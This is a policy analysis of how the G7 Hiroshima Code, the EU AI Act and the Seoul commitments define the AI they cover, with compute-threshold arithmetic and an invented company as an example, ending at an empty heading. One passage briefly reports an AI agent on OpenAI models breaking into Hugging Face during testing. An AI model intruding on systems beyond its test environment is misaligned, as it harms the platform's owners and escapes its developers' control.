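# How the G7 Hiroshima Code, the EU AI Act and the Seoul commitments define the AI they cover

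## The three instruments and what a scope definition has to settle

Since 2023, governments have tried several ways of setting rules for the organisations that build the most powerful AI. Three of the resulting instruments apply across borders: a code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, the European Union's AI Act, and a set of safety commitments that companies made at the AI Seoul Summit. The three set broadly similar expectations for developers, who should test their AI for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks they find, protect the AI from theft, and disclose some of this to the public or to regulators.

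Each instrument has a scope definition, which sets out which AI and which organisations it applies to, and each uses a different term. The G7 wrote of "advanced AI systems". EU legislators wrote of "general-purpose AI models", with a stricter class for those "with systemic risk". The companies at Seoul made their pledges about "frontier AI". Treating these terms as synonyms causes few problems for the largest companies' largest models, but for smaller developers, older models and products built on somebody else's model, the choice of term can decide whether any rule applies.

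### Who adopted them, and with what legal force

The Hiroshima Code, dated 30 October 2023, is the oldest of the three instruments. Its full name is the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems. In the *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), issued the same day, the G7 leaders "welcome" the Code and call on developers to commit to applying it. The text of the Code, part of the Hiroshima AI Process' *Documents of Achievement*, describes it as "voluntary guidance" for developers to follow while governments work out more lasting rules. A developer breaks no law by ignoring the Code, and each jurisdiction is free to implement it in its own way. The G7 leaders also promised to work with the OECD on ways of monitoring whether organisations do what the Code recommends.

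The AI Act is an EU law, adopted in June 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 and in force since 1 August 2024. Much of it concerns particular uses of AI, such as recruitment or credit scoring, but Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models whatever their use. Under Article 113, as amended in 2026 (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*), the duties in that chapter have applied since 2 August 2025, but the article on fines for model providers has applied only since 2 August 2026. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has also been able to investigate providers and order corrective measures since August 2026. The Commission can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office sent model providers the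 first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Providers that already had a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring it into line with the Act, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. In July 2026, the EU postponed requirements for high-risk AI systems through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus. *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), from the legal directory Legal 500, confirms that the dates for model providers did not change.

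The Commission has supplemented the Act with two non-binding documents. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) sets out its interpretation of the scope rules. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines. The second document is a voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and separate from the Hiroshima Code. Signing and following it gives providers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Providers that do not sign have the same legal duties and must show compliance by other means. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and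 security, and Soares noted that Meta had not signed.

The Seoul commitments are promises by companies. The governments of the United Kingdom and the Republic of Korea announced them on 21 May 2024 at the AI Seoul Summit, which followed the UK's Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. Sixteen companies signed at the start, including firms from China and the United Arab Emirates. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The text, available in the policy archive AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), states that the commitments are voluntary, though some are demanding. Each company undertook to publish a safety framework setting thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. The text names no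 authority that could hold a company to this.

### Five questions

Any scope definition of this kind has to settle five questions: whether it covers models or systems, how capable the AI must be, which organisation carries the duty, at what point in the AI's life the duty begins, and in which territory it applies.

The rest of this report relies on the distinction between an AI model and an AI system. An AI model is a trained network, made up of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training has adjusted until the network produces useful output. An AI system is a usable product or service built on one or more models, with an interface, tools and safeguards around them. ChatGPT, for example, is a system built on OpenAI's GPT models. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, as published online by the European Commission, defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but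 not "AI model" on its own, so the boundary between models and systems has to come from elsewhere in the Act. One marker of a system is an interface. The Commission explains that an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with some independence, will typically contain a general-purpose model and will typically count as a system because it has an interface. The rules for general-purpose models and the rules for systems can then both apply to the same software.

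The distinction between models and systems matters to legislators because one model can be part of thousands of systems. Rules for models therefore apply to a few developers upstream, while rules for systems apply to many businesses downstream. A filter that blocks dangerous requests may also be part of the system rather than the model, in which case anyone who obtains only the model gets it without the filter.

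The G7 includes "the most advanced foundation models" among advanced AI systems, but the Hiroshima AI Process documents don't define "foundation model". The term, common among researchers since 2021, means a model trained on broad data so that others can adapt it to many tasks. It overlaps heavily with the EU's "general-purpose AI model".

Capability is the hardest of the five to define. All three instruments tie it in some way to "the most advanced" AI of the day, a standard that shifts as AI improves. EU legislators also set a numerical threshold, presuming that a model belongs to the stricter class once its training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

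Several organisations are often involved in developing and selling a model, so a scope definition has to settle which of them is responsible for what. For example, a hospital group might fine-tune a model from Mistral AI on medical records, and a software firm might build the result into a product for doctors. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of data, and it costs far less than training a model from scratch. The EU AI Act assigns responsibility through the concept of a "provider", roughly the organisation that puts a model on the EU market under its own name. Under the voluntary instruments, the responsible organisations are those that have chosen to take part.

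Most of the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply once a provider places a model on the EU market. The European Commission, however, considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run, the first phase of training, which builds general abilities, and a provider may have to notify the Commission before that run is complete. In July 2026, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while the models were being tested. Some lawyers argued that the Act does not cover models still in testing. A Commission official replied, according to the Italian news site Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes applicable once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU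 market. This is a broad reading, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, and no court has yet ruled on it.

Of the three instruments, only the EU AI Act has a territorial test. The Act applies to a provider anywhere in the world once its model is on the EU market.

| Question | Hiroshima Code | AI Act, Chapter V | Seoul commitments |
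|---|---|---|---|
| Model or system? | Systems, a term that here includes foundation models | Models, also when they sit inside a system | Both |
| How capable? | "The most advanced"; no number | Broadly capable; stricter class for the most advanced, presumed above 10^25 operations | On a level with the most advanced models; no number |
| Which organisation? | Any developer of such systems, public or private, that chooses to follow it | The provider, whether it agrees or not | Organisations that signed |
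| From what point? | Design through to use | Most duties from placing on the EU market; notification can come earlier | Across the lifecycle; before and during training "as appropriate" |
| Which territory? | None specified | The EU market, wherever the provider is based | None specified |

### Measuring the size of a training run

One of the three instruments includes a figure for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP measures an amount of computation and is easily confused with FLOPS, which chip makers use for speed in operations per second.

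Heim and Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that training compute is currently the most suitable metric for identifying models that deserve regulators' attention, because it correlates with models' capabilities and risks. The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but uses it because providers can estimate it fairly easily.

For a typical language model the estimate takes one line:

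C = 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens, which are the words or parts of words that the model processes during training, with repeats counted each time. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass, in which the network processes the token and makes a prediction, uses each parameter in about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which calculates how to correct each parameter, takes about twice as many, so four more.

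Suppose a developer trains a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. Then C = 6 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is less than a hundredth of 10^25. Reaching 10^25 FLOP with a model of the same size would require about 167 trillion tokens.

Because the formula multiplies model size by the amount of training data, a small model can take more compute to train than a larger one. The annex to the European Commission's guidelines gives two real but unnamed models as examples. One has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The other has only 600 million parameters but 36 trillion training tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

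For mixture-of-experts models, N in the formula should be the number of active parameters, those that process any one token, and not the total. These models divide parts of the network into many sub-networks ("experts"), and a routing component sends each token through only a few of them, so the parameters in the other experts do no arithmetic for that token. A model with 100 billion parameters, of which 10 billion are active, trained on 1 trillion tokens takes roughly the same 6 × 10^22 FLOP as the model above. Using the total would give 6 × 10^23, ten times too much. The Commission's annex offers the short formula only for "dense" models, in which every parameter processes every token, and has no worked example for mixture-of-experts models. Its more general rule, which multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass, does lead to the active count. Still, the Commission's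 research centre acknowledges in its *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* that complex architectures remain a known difficulty.

A developer can also avoid the question by estimating compute from hardware use, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, the chip's peak speed and the share of that speed actually achieved. The annex's example is an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours. At a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, this gives about 10^23 FLOP. The guidelines let a provider use either method, provided that in its best judgement the estimate is accurate to within 30%.

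### Three senses of "covered"

Saying that an instrument covers a developer can mean different things. It can mean that the developer's model fits the instrument's definition, that the developer has joined by signing the instrument or reporting under it, or that an authority can enforce the instrument if the developer does nothing.

Tern Labs, an invented company based in Toronto, has used 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model that matches the best on the market. It sells access in Canada and the United States, and its contracts clearly rule out any use in the EU. It signed the Seoul commitments but has never endorsed the Hiroshima Code. Its model fits the wording of all three instruments, because it is an advanced AI system under the Hiroshima Code and frontier AI under the Seoul commitments, and it has the capabilities of the EU AI Act's stricter class. Nobody can enforce any of the three against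 Tern, however. If it drops its safety framework, it will face awkward questions from journalists and perhaps the Canadian government, but no fine under any of these instruments.

Now Tern starts selling access to customers in Paris. Not one parameter of the model has changed, yet Tern has become a provider under the AI Act, with the full duties of the stricter class and a regulator that can fine it. Its consent is beside the point. It may sign the Code of Practice or decline to, and this affects how it proves compliance, not whether it must comply. (Meta is in something like this position for any general-purpose model it places on the EU market: it signed at Seoul, it has not signed the Code of Practice, and the Act applies to it regardless.)

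Tern also sells a small model that only transcribes recorded speech. Although Tern signed the Seoul commitments, they don't cover this model, because the signatories limited their pledges to frontier AI and a transcription tool is far from that. The model is also too narrow to be a general-purpose AI model under the Act.

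## "Advanced AI systems" in the Hiroshima Code

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* has no list of definitions. In the opening sentence, the G7 offers voluntary guidance to organisations that develop "the most advanced AI systems". It uses the word "including" to add "the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems", and shortens the whole phrase to "advanced AI systems" from there on. Readers can judge whether the Code concerns a particular developer only from this phrase, the text around it, and how the G7 and the OECD have applied it since.

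### The defining clause

The G7 did not set a cut-off for "most advanced", so the phrase could refer to only the three or four strongest models in the world, or to every model within a couple of years of them.

The clause also doesn't specify which abilities make a system advanced. A model can write excellent Japanese but be mediocre at programming. The set of most advanced systems also changes over time. GPT-4 was among the strongest models available when the G7 leaders welcomed the Code in October 2023. Developers have since released much stronger ones, so GPT-4 is presumably no longer one of "the most advanced". It is unclear when that changed, and whether a company that still offers a model of that age should keep following the Code for it.

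Because of the word "including", foundation models and generative AI (which produces text, images or other content) are only examples. A system of another kind, such as one that drives a car, could in principle qualify if it were advanced enough. It is unclear whether the second "most advanced" applies only to foundation models or also to generative AI systems. If it applies only to foundation models, then every generative AI system counts as an example of the most advanced AI, which sounds odd today but less so for a text drafted within a year of ChatGPT's release. The Hiroshima AI Process website, which Japan's government runs, omits "most" and uses the phrase "advanced AI systems, including foundational models and generative AI".

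Unlike the EU AI Act, the Code sets no threshold for training compute. It also sets no benchmark (a standard test on which different models receive comparable scores). Either could have removed most of these doubts. Nor does the Code name a body to rule on doubtful cases. The G7 called the Code a "living document" and promised to review it, so a later version could add any of these.

### A narrow and a broad reading

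On a narrow reading, the Code concerns only the leading models of the day. The clearest evidence is the repeated "most". The risks that the G7 listed under the first of the Code's eleven actions also support this reading, since few small models raise such worries. Developers should look out for AI that makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons easier to obtain, AI that helps attackers break into computers, models that copy themselves or train other models, and events that set off a chain reaction affecting an entire city. The sixth action recommends secure storage for model weights and a programme to detect insider threats, which makes most sense for a model that somebody would go to great lengths to steal. Business at OECD, which represents business at the organisation, took the narrow view in its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025),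 describing the Code's reporting scheme as one for developers of "the most advanced AI systems".

However, the list of risks also includes bias, discrimination, disinformation and breaches of privacy, which even an ordinary chatbot can cause.

The Code can be read broadly, as covering generative AI in general. A presentation by Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI, 2025) quotes the communiqué of the May 2023 Hiroshima summit, in which the G7 leaders asked their ministers to begin discussions on "generative AI", without limiting the request to the most advanced systems. In the Code, the G7 invites endorsements from academia, civil society and the public sector as well as from companies, and few universities or charities could pay to train a leading model. The Code says organisations should apply the actions at "all stages of the lifecycle", from design to use, and recommends a risk-based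 approach, with measures in proportion to the danger.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The invitation to universities and charities concerns who may endorse the Code, and the lifecycle sentence concerns when in a system's life the actions apply. Neither passage lowers the level of capability a system needs to be covered. A public research institute with a supercomputer could train one of the strongest models in the world and follow the Code from the first design meeting, which would be consistent with the narrow reading.

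The risk-based approach is a better argument for the broad reading. If a developer of a small model only has to take small precautions, a wide scope does little harm, and the drafters had less reason to define it exactly. Still, the narrow reading fits the definition's wording better, because the repeated "most" adds almost nothing under the broad one.

### Developers, users and "all AI actors"

The G7's documents differ on which organisations should follow the guidance. The *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, from October 2023, uses the same definition as the Code and has nearly the same eleven headings. But the G7 addressed these principles to organisations "developing and using" the most advanced AI systems, and added that they should apply to "all AI actors".

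The Code's opening sentence mentions only organisations that develop advanced AI systems, and the Code refers to "all stages of the lifecycle" where the Guiding Principles refer to "all AI actors". The Guiding Principles therefore clearly cover a hospital that uses another company's model. Whether the Code also covers it depends on how much weight the reader gives to the word "use" at the end of the lifecycle sentence.

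In December 2023, the G7's digital and technology ministers adopted a policy framework. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes it as combining guiding principles for all AI actors with the Code, which gives developers more detailed guidance. ("HAIP" stands for Hiroshima AI Process.) Having separate principles for all actors suggests that the ministers saw the Code as guidance for developers. This division doesn't show how advanced the AI must be, because the principles for all actors also concern "advanced AI systems".

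### How reporting widened the scope

The Code's scope became a practical question when organisations began reporting on what they were doing. In 2024, the G7 asked the OECD to find ways of monitoring the use of the Code. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the request concerned organisations "choosing to implement it", so participation was voluntary from the start. On 7 February 2025, the OECD launched a reporting framework based on a questionnaire, and it publishes every set of answers online. By then, 13 companies had promised to take part, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI and several large Japanese firms, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*.

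The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, refers to "advanced AI systems" in many of its questions without defining the term. It also does not distinguish between organisations that train models and those that use them. Bogen and colleagues report that, for the purposes of participation, the OECD understands advanced AI systems as machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This is in substance the OECD's definition of any AI system, and it includes spam filters.

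No one checks whether a participant's AI is advanced. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* explains that OECD staff verify that the organisation is based in an eligible jurisdiction, has answered all the questions, and has provided working links. They do not assess the substance of the answers. Eligible jurisdictions, according to Bogen and colleagues, are members of the OECD, members of the Global Partnership on AI (an international forum on AI policy), and other countries that adhere to the OECD's recommendation on AI. The only real entry condition is therefore where the organisation is based, although the Code itself has no territorial limit. The OECD can remove a participant for failing to report for more than a year, giving inaccurate information, or acting inconsistently with its own report, but not because its AI isn't advanced.

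In April 2025, the OECD published the first reports, from a mixed group of 19 organisations named in its *A milestone in international AI transparency*. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but also four telecoms companies (KDDI, NTT and SoftBank from Japan, and TELUS from Canada), some very small firms, and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. The school's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is a first-person account by one author of a plan for governing AI in schools that no school had yet put into practice. He says that he does not train foundation models.

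By late November 2025, there were 24 reports. Bogen and colleagues counted 18 from large organisations and three from organisations with fewer than ten employees. They found that eight organisations had written mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers (organisations that use AI systems), while the rest mixed the two or took another approach. The Indian IT company Infosys became the 25th organisation to report on 29 December, and the total was still 25 on the framework's first anniversary in February 2026.

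The OECD made the wide scope official in May 2026, when it announced that version 2.0 of the framework extended "beyond large model developers to the broader ecosystem of AI developers and deployers" (OECD, 2026). The change also responded to participants in the first round, who, according to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, had suggested separate tracks for different kinds of organisation.

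The OECD's new questionnaire, the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, first asks each organisation for its role and allows more than one answer. Model developers design, build and train models. Application developers build products or services that integrate models. Deployers put the finished systems to use. They all fill in the same form, but for each of the 31 numbered questions, the OECD marks which roles it recommends should answer. It recommends 22 questions to deployers and only one, about the sources of training data, to model developers alone.

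The questionnaire also borrows from the other two instruments, but it does not define an advanced AI system. To explain what a model developer is, the OECD uses the EU's term "general-purpose AI models" next to "foundation models", and a footnote cites the Seoul commitments as an example of thresholds based on capability.

Participation has grown under the new version. The OECD's *Browse Reports* shows 35 new reports between 2 October and 19 November 2026, bringing the total to 60. Sixteen of the new reports came from organisations that had reported in the first round, assuming that an unnamed American entry is Google's, as the equivalent entry was in 2025. In all, 44 organisations have reported at least once. The newcomers include Cohere, a Canadian model developer, and RATP, which runs the Paris metro. Ten of the 35 new reports are French. France had no participants in the first round,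 and it held the G7 presidency in 2026, which suggests that a government's encouragement affects who reports more than the definition's wording does.

At the launch, the OECD (2026) published a list of more than 50 organisations that had pledged to report using the new version. Mistral AI, Amazon and SoftBank were among them, but none had a 2026 report online by 19 November. Amazon and SoftBank had reported in 2025.

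### Three test cases

The Code clearly covers Anthropic, which develops some of the strongest models in the world and so falls within both readings. It has also reported in both rounds. It is less clear which of its models are covered. Like its competitors, Anthropic also sells smaller, cheaper models, which may fall outside the Code on the narrow reading. This affects which releases should have a transparency report, because the third action calls for one on every significant new release of an advanced AI system. The OECD's framework does little to settle this, because it collects information about organisations more than about models. Bogen and colleagues found that, of the first 24 reports, 13 described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on specific models. The OECD's list shows that Anthropic takes part, but not which of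 its models the company considers advanced.

NTT, the Japanese telecoms company, is harder to classify. NTT's *AI With Trust and Integrity* (2024) describes its language model, tsuzumi, as "small" and "flexible". In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), the company writes that it is researching "extremely lightweight models" for Japanese, which it contrasts with very large ones such as GPT-4. NTT is probably outside the Code on the narrow reading, because it presents its models as a lightweight alternative to the leading ones, but inside it on the broad reading, because tsuzumi is generative AI.

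NTT might reply that size is the wrong measure, since it is aiming for high performance in Japanese. NTT Technical Review (2026) describes the successor, tsuzumi 2, as "high-performance" as well as low-cost. The definition does not rule out reading "advanced" as advanced at a particular language, so a small model might qualify even on a fairly strict reading. In one answer in its report, NTT says that its systems integrate existing foundation models, which it does not currently train further. In others, it describes research on its own models and the care it takes over training data. NTT is therefore a developer in some of its work and a deployer or integrator in the rest, and it has still reported in both rounds.

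Some firms only deploy AI, such as an insurer whose customer service chatbot another company built on one of OpenAI's latest models. The insurer has a better claim than NTT to be working with "the most advanced" AI, because the model underneath its chatbot is near the top of the field. But it doesn't fit the Code's opening sentence, which is about organisations "developing" such systems. The insurer could argue that the lifecycle sentence includes it, because that sentence mentions deployment and use, and the Guiding Principles explicitly include it. Version 2.0 of the reporting framework has a box for deployers that it can tick.

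Before that box existed, the OECD had already accepted reports from organisations that fit the definition even less closely. TELUS Digital, a subsidiary of TELUS, marked several sections of its 2025 report as not applicable because, according to Bogen and colleagues, it does not deploy advanced AI systems. The OECD still lists it as a participant.

### Is a self-selected scope a scope at all?

The Code's definition of advanced AI systems does not appear to exclude any organisation that wants to take part. TELUS Digital took part even though, by its own account, it does not deploy the kind of AI in question. The definition does not require anyone to take part either. Meta and xAI both develop large models, but neither appears on the OECD's list of participants. Perhaps they should, but the Code gives no basis for telling them so beyond a general call to follow it. In effect, organisations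 decide for themselves whether they are covered, and removing the word "advanced" from the reporting framework would not change who may take part.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the scope vague. In a law with fines, a vague scope would be unfair because firms could not tell whether they were breaking the law. Under a voluntary code, a school that reports without needing to loses some time and perhaps learns something. *The HAIP Reporting Framework: Feedback on a quiet revolution in AI transparency*, an article on the OECD's website, draws on interviews with 11 of the first 19 participants and describes the ambiguity as both a strength and a source of uncertainty. The broad definition let in organisations working with small language models, open-weight AI (models whose weights anyone can download) and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents and passes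 them to a language model before it answers. Preparing a report made different departments talk to each other and agree on who was responsible for what, and many participants valued this work about as much as the finished document.

A stricter definition might also have put off organisations that the OECD wanted to attract. Bogen and colleagues found that some specialised firms that might have benefited saw the framework as mainly a forum for developers of foundation models. But according to the same researchers, including such different organisations makes the reports hard to compare, since some are about models and others about company policy. Version 2.0 should help because readers can now compare deployers with each other, but it groups participants by role, not by how capable their AI is.

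An open scope works well if the reporting is meant to spread good practice, since that benefits from wide participation. But the G7 also asked the OECD to monitor use of the Code, which requires knowing who was supposed to use it. Forty-four organisations have reported. If the Code covers only the leading models, there are perhaps a dozen or two relevant developers worldwide, most of the 44 are not among them, and the absence of Meta and xAI is a serious gap. If it covers generative AI in general, thousands of organisations could have reported and 44 is a tiny share. The definition doesn't settle which reading is correct, so the objection seems right for monitoring. The OECD could partly address it without excluding anyone by asking each participant which of its systems it considers advanced, and why.

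## "General-purpose AI model" and "provider" in the EU AI Act

Unlike the Hiroshima Code, Chapter V of the EU AI Act is binding, so a developer has to work out whether its model fits the definition in Article 3(63) and whether the developer or another firm is the provider. Providers must document the model for regulators and for businesses that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used to train the model.

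### The elements of Article 3(63)

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model mainly by its ability. Such a model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The word "competently" presumably excludes a model that attempts many tasks but does most of them badly. Legislators did not say how many tasks make a wide range, and the European Commission considers a precise list unfeasible because the models and their uses vary so much.

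It must also be possible to integrate the model into a variety of downstream systems or applications. The definition applies however the provider puts the model on the market, whether as downloadable weights or through paid online access.

The definition mentions one training method, self-supervision on a large amount of data. It introduces this method with the word "including", so a model built in another way can still qualify. In self-supervised training, a model learns from data that nobody has to label. A language model, for instance, learns by predicting the next word of a text and checking it against the actual word.

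The definition ends with an exception for models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, limits the exception to models used at that stage for the "sole purpose" of such work. The Act applies as usual if the developer later markets the model.

Article 3(66) separately defines a "general-purpose AI system" as an AI system based on a general-purpose AI model that can serve a variety of purposes, either directly or as part of other systems. ChatGPT fits this description. An insurer's chatbot built on the same model probably does not if it only answers questions about claims. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* (2024), from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, notes that general-purpose AI systems are a subset of AI systems and fall outside the rules of Chapter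 V.

A company that puts its own model into its own product therefore has duties for both, on different timetables. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output as artificial. The Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives them until 2 December 2026 to do so for systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026, and the amended text expressly includes general-purpose AI systems.

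### The 10^23 criterion

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set an indicative criterion for whether a model has "significant generality". The model must have been trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the figure at which the Act presumes high-impact capabilities. It must also be able to generate language, images from text or video from text. Language can be text, including computer code, or audio, including speech.

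The Commission gives language priority because models that generate it can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, which gives them a wider range of abilities than any other kind of output would. It accepts that image and video models usually have a narrower range, but includes them because flexible generation of visual content can also serve many distinct tasks.

The figure of 10^23 is based on recital 98 of the Act, which suggests that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale, should count as general. If training compute is estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, a model with one billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. To check that this was realistic, the Commission estimated the compute of eight widely used models with between 600 million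 and 3.8 billion parameters, and got results from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

The Commission's April 2025 consultation draft had set the figure ten times lower, at 10^22 FLOP, according to *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models* by De Boel, Mithal and colleagues. The final guidelines explain that several of the draft's reference models were below 10^23 FLOP, but academic groups and research non-profits had trained those purely for research, and the Commission decided that they did not represent the models the Act should cover. Even the higher figure covers many models. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that the research institute Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that used this much compute and another 126 that possibly did.

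The criterion can be wrong in both directions, as the European Commission acknowledges. A model that meets it is not a general-purpose model if, exceptionally, it lacks generality or can't competently perform a wide range of tasks. A model that fails it can still be one. The guidelines contain a series of examples, most of them about narrow models that took a lot of compute:

| What the model does | Training compute | Meets the criterion? | General-purpose model? |
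|---|---|---|---|
| Generates text, after training on a broad range of text | 10^24 FLOP | Yes | Likely |
| Generates text, but can't do a wide range of tasks | 10^22 FLOP | No | No |
| Transcribes speech | 10^24 FLOP | Yes | No, if that is all it does well |
| Reads text aloud | 10^24 FLOP | Yes | No, if that is all it does well |
| Increases the resolution of images | 10^24 FLOP | Yes | No, if that is all it does well |
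| Generates music from prompts that include lyrics | 10^24 FLOP | Yes | No, if that is all it does well |
| Plays chess or video games | 10^24 FLOP | No | No, if that is all it does well |
| Models weather patterns | 10^24 FLOP | No | No, if that is all it does well |

The criterion refers to generating images from text, but the Commission treats a model that sharpens photographs as meeting it, even though such a model starts from an image. The Commission then excludes the model for being too narrow. The model would be excluded either way, but a developer of image tools might reasonably have thought that the criterion did not apply to them.

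None of the examples shows the opposite error, a general model below 10^23 FLOP, but the annex to the guidelines contains a plausible candidate. The model with 3.8 billion parameters is the only one of the eight below 10^23. It has well over the billion parameters mentioned in recital 98, and its 3.3 trillion training tokens are a large amount of data by most standards. Read literally, the recital implies that the model is general-purpose, while the criterion implies that it is not. The reverse is true of the model with 600 million parameters, which exceeds 10^23 FLOP.

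Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, could make such cases more common. For models outside the systemic-risk class, the Commission counts only the compute that contributes directly to updating the model's own parameters, so it excludes the compute used to train the larger model. A small model could therefore gain a good deal of general ability from the larger one and stay below the criterion.

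### A compute figure in a technology-neutral law

One objection to the criterion is that it departs from technology-neutral law, which describes what a product does rather than how it works, so that legislators need not rewrite it whenever engineers change their methods. Article 3(63) is mostly written this way, but the 10^23 figure reflects how much compute developers typically used for small language models in 2025. If better methods let them build equally general models with a tenth of the compute, the criterion will miss models it was meant to include. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) raised doubts about whether the Act was future-proof and enforceable, but it addressed the Act's general approach and appeared a year before the guidelines.

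The argument for a compute threshold is that firms need a test they can apply in advance. A developer knows its compute budget before training begins but can measure the model's abilities only afterwards, and there is no agreed way to test for "a wide range of distinct tasks". The European Commission wanted conditions that are "simple to check", since many organisations have to make this assessment and some are small. A spokesperson told The Stack that companies should find it fairly easy to tell whether the criterion covers their models. The Commission can also change the threshold without new legislation, because it appears only in the guidelines.

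The compute threshold works well for a typical language model trained with 10^24 FLOP, because the developer can tell whether the model counts as general-purpose before buying any computer time. It works less well for specialised models and those near the threshold, where the developer must interpret the wording of Article 3(63) itself. The guidelines can't override the Act, which remains technology-neutral, so a firm with a very capable model trained with 5 × 10^22 FLOP can't treat the threshold as a guarantee that it has no duties.

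The Commission may eventually add benchmarks, and the law firm Orrick expects the guidelines to evolve with the technology (*EU Commission*, 2025). No revision had appeared by spring 2026. In late April, the European Commission's information page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* still presented them as current, and on 1 May the official download page still carried the date of 18 July 2025. The Digital Omnibus also left the definitions of a general-purpose AI model and system unchanged. Its amendments to Article 3 concern only safety components and the size of companies.

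### Who is the provider

Under Article 3(3), a provider is a person, company, public authority or other body that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. A company that gives its model away can still be a provider.

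The European Commission gives examples of who counts as the provider. If a company commissions a model from a contractor and markets it, the company is the provider, not the contractor. If a developer uploads its model to an online repository run by someone else, the developer is the provider. For a model built by a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator or the consortium itself, depending on the circumstances.

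A model can reach the market as a download, through a cloud service or through an API, which lets other software send requests to it. It can also reach the market inside a product, such as a chatbot on a website or a mobile app, or when the developer copies it onto a customer's computers. The Commission also counts some purely internal uses as placing a model on the market.

Providers based outside the EU have the same duties as those inside it, and most must appoint an authorised representative established in the EU before placing a model on the EU market.

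Suppose that before Tern Labs, the invented Toronto company, started selling in Paris, a software firm in Montreal built Tern's model into a translation app and sold the app in France. On the Commission's reading, the model is on the EU market as soon as the app is. Tern would normally be the model's provider, even if it had never dealt with a European customer. But if Tern has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use of the model in the EU, including as part of other firms' systems, the Montreal firm becomes the provider of both the model and the app.

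This prevents a model from being used in the EU with nobody responsible for it. But the Montreal firm would have to document a model it didn't train and summarise training data it has probably never seen. Because Tern's model took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the firm would also have the duties of the systemic-risk class. Unless Tern helped, withdrawing the app would probably be easier than complying.

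The legal basis is also open to challenge. Article 3(3) refers to those who develop a model or have it developed, but the Montreal firm only bought access to a finished product. A court might accept the Commission's reading because rejecting it would leave a gap in the law, but the firm has a decent argument based on the wording.

### The one-third rule for downstream modifiers

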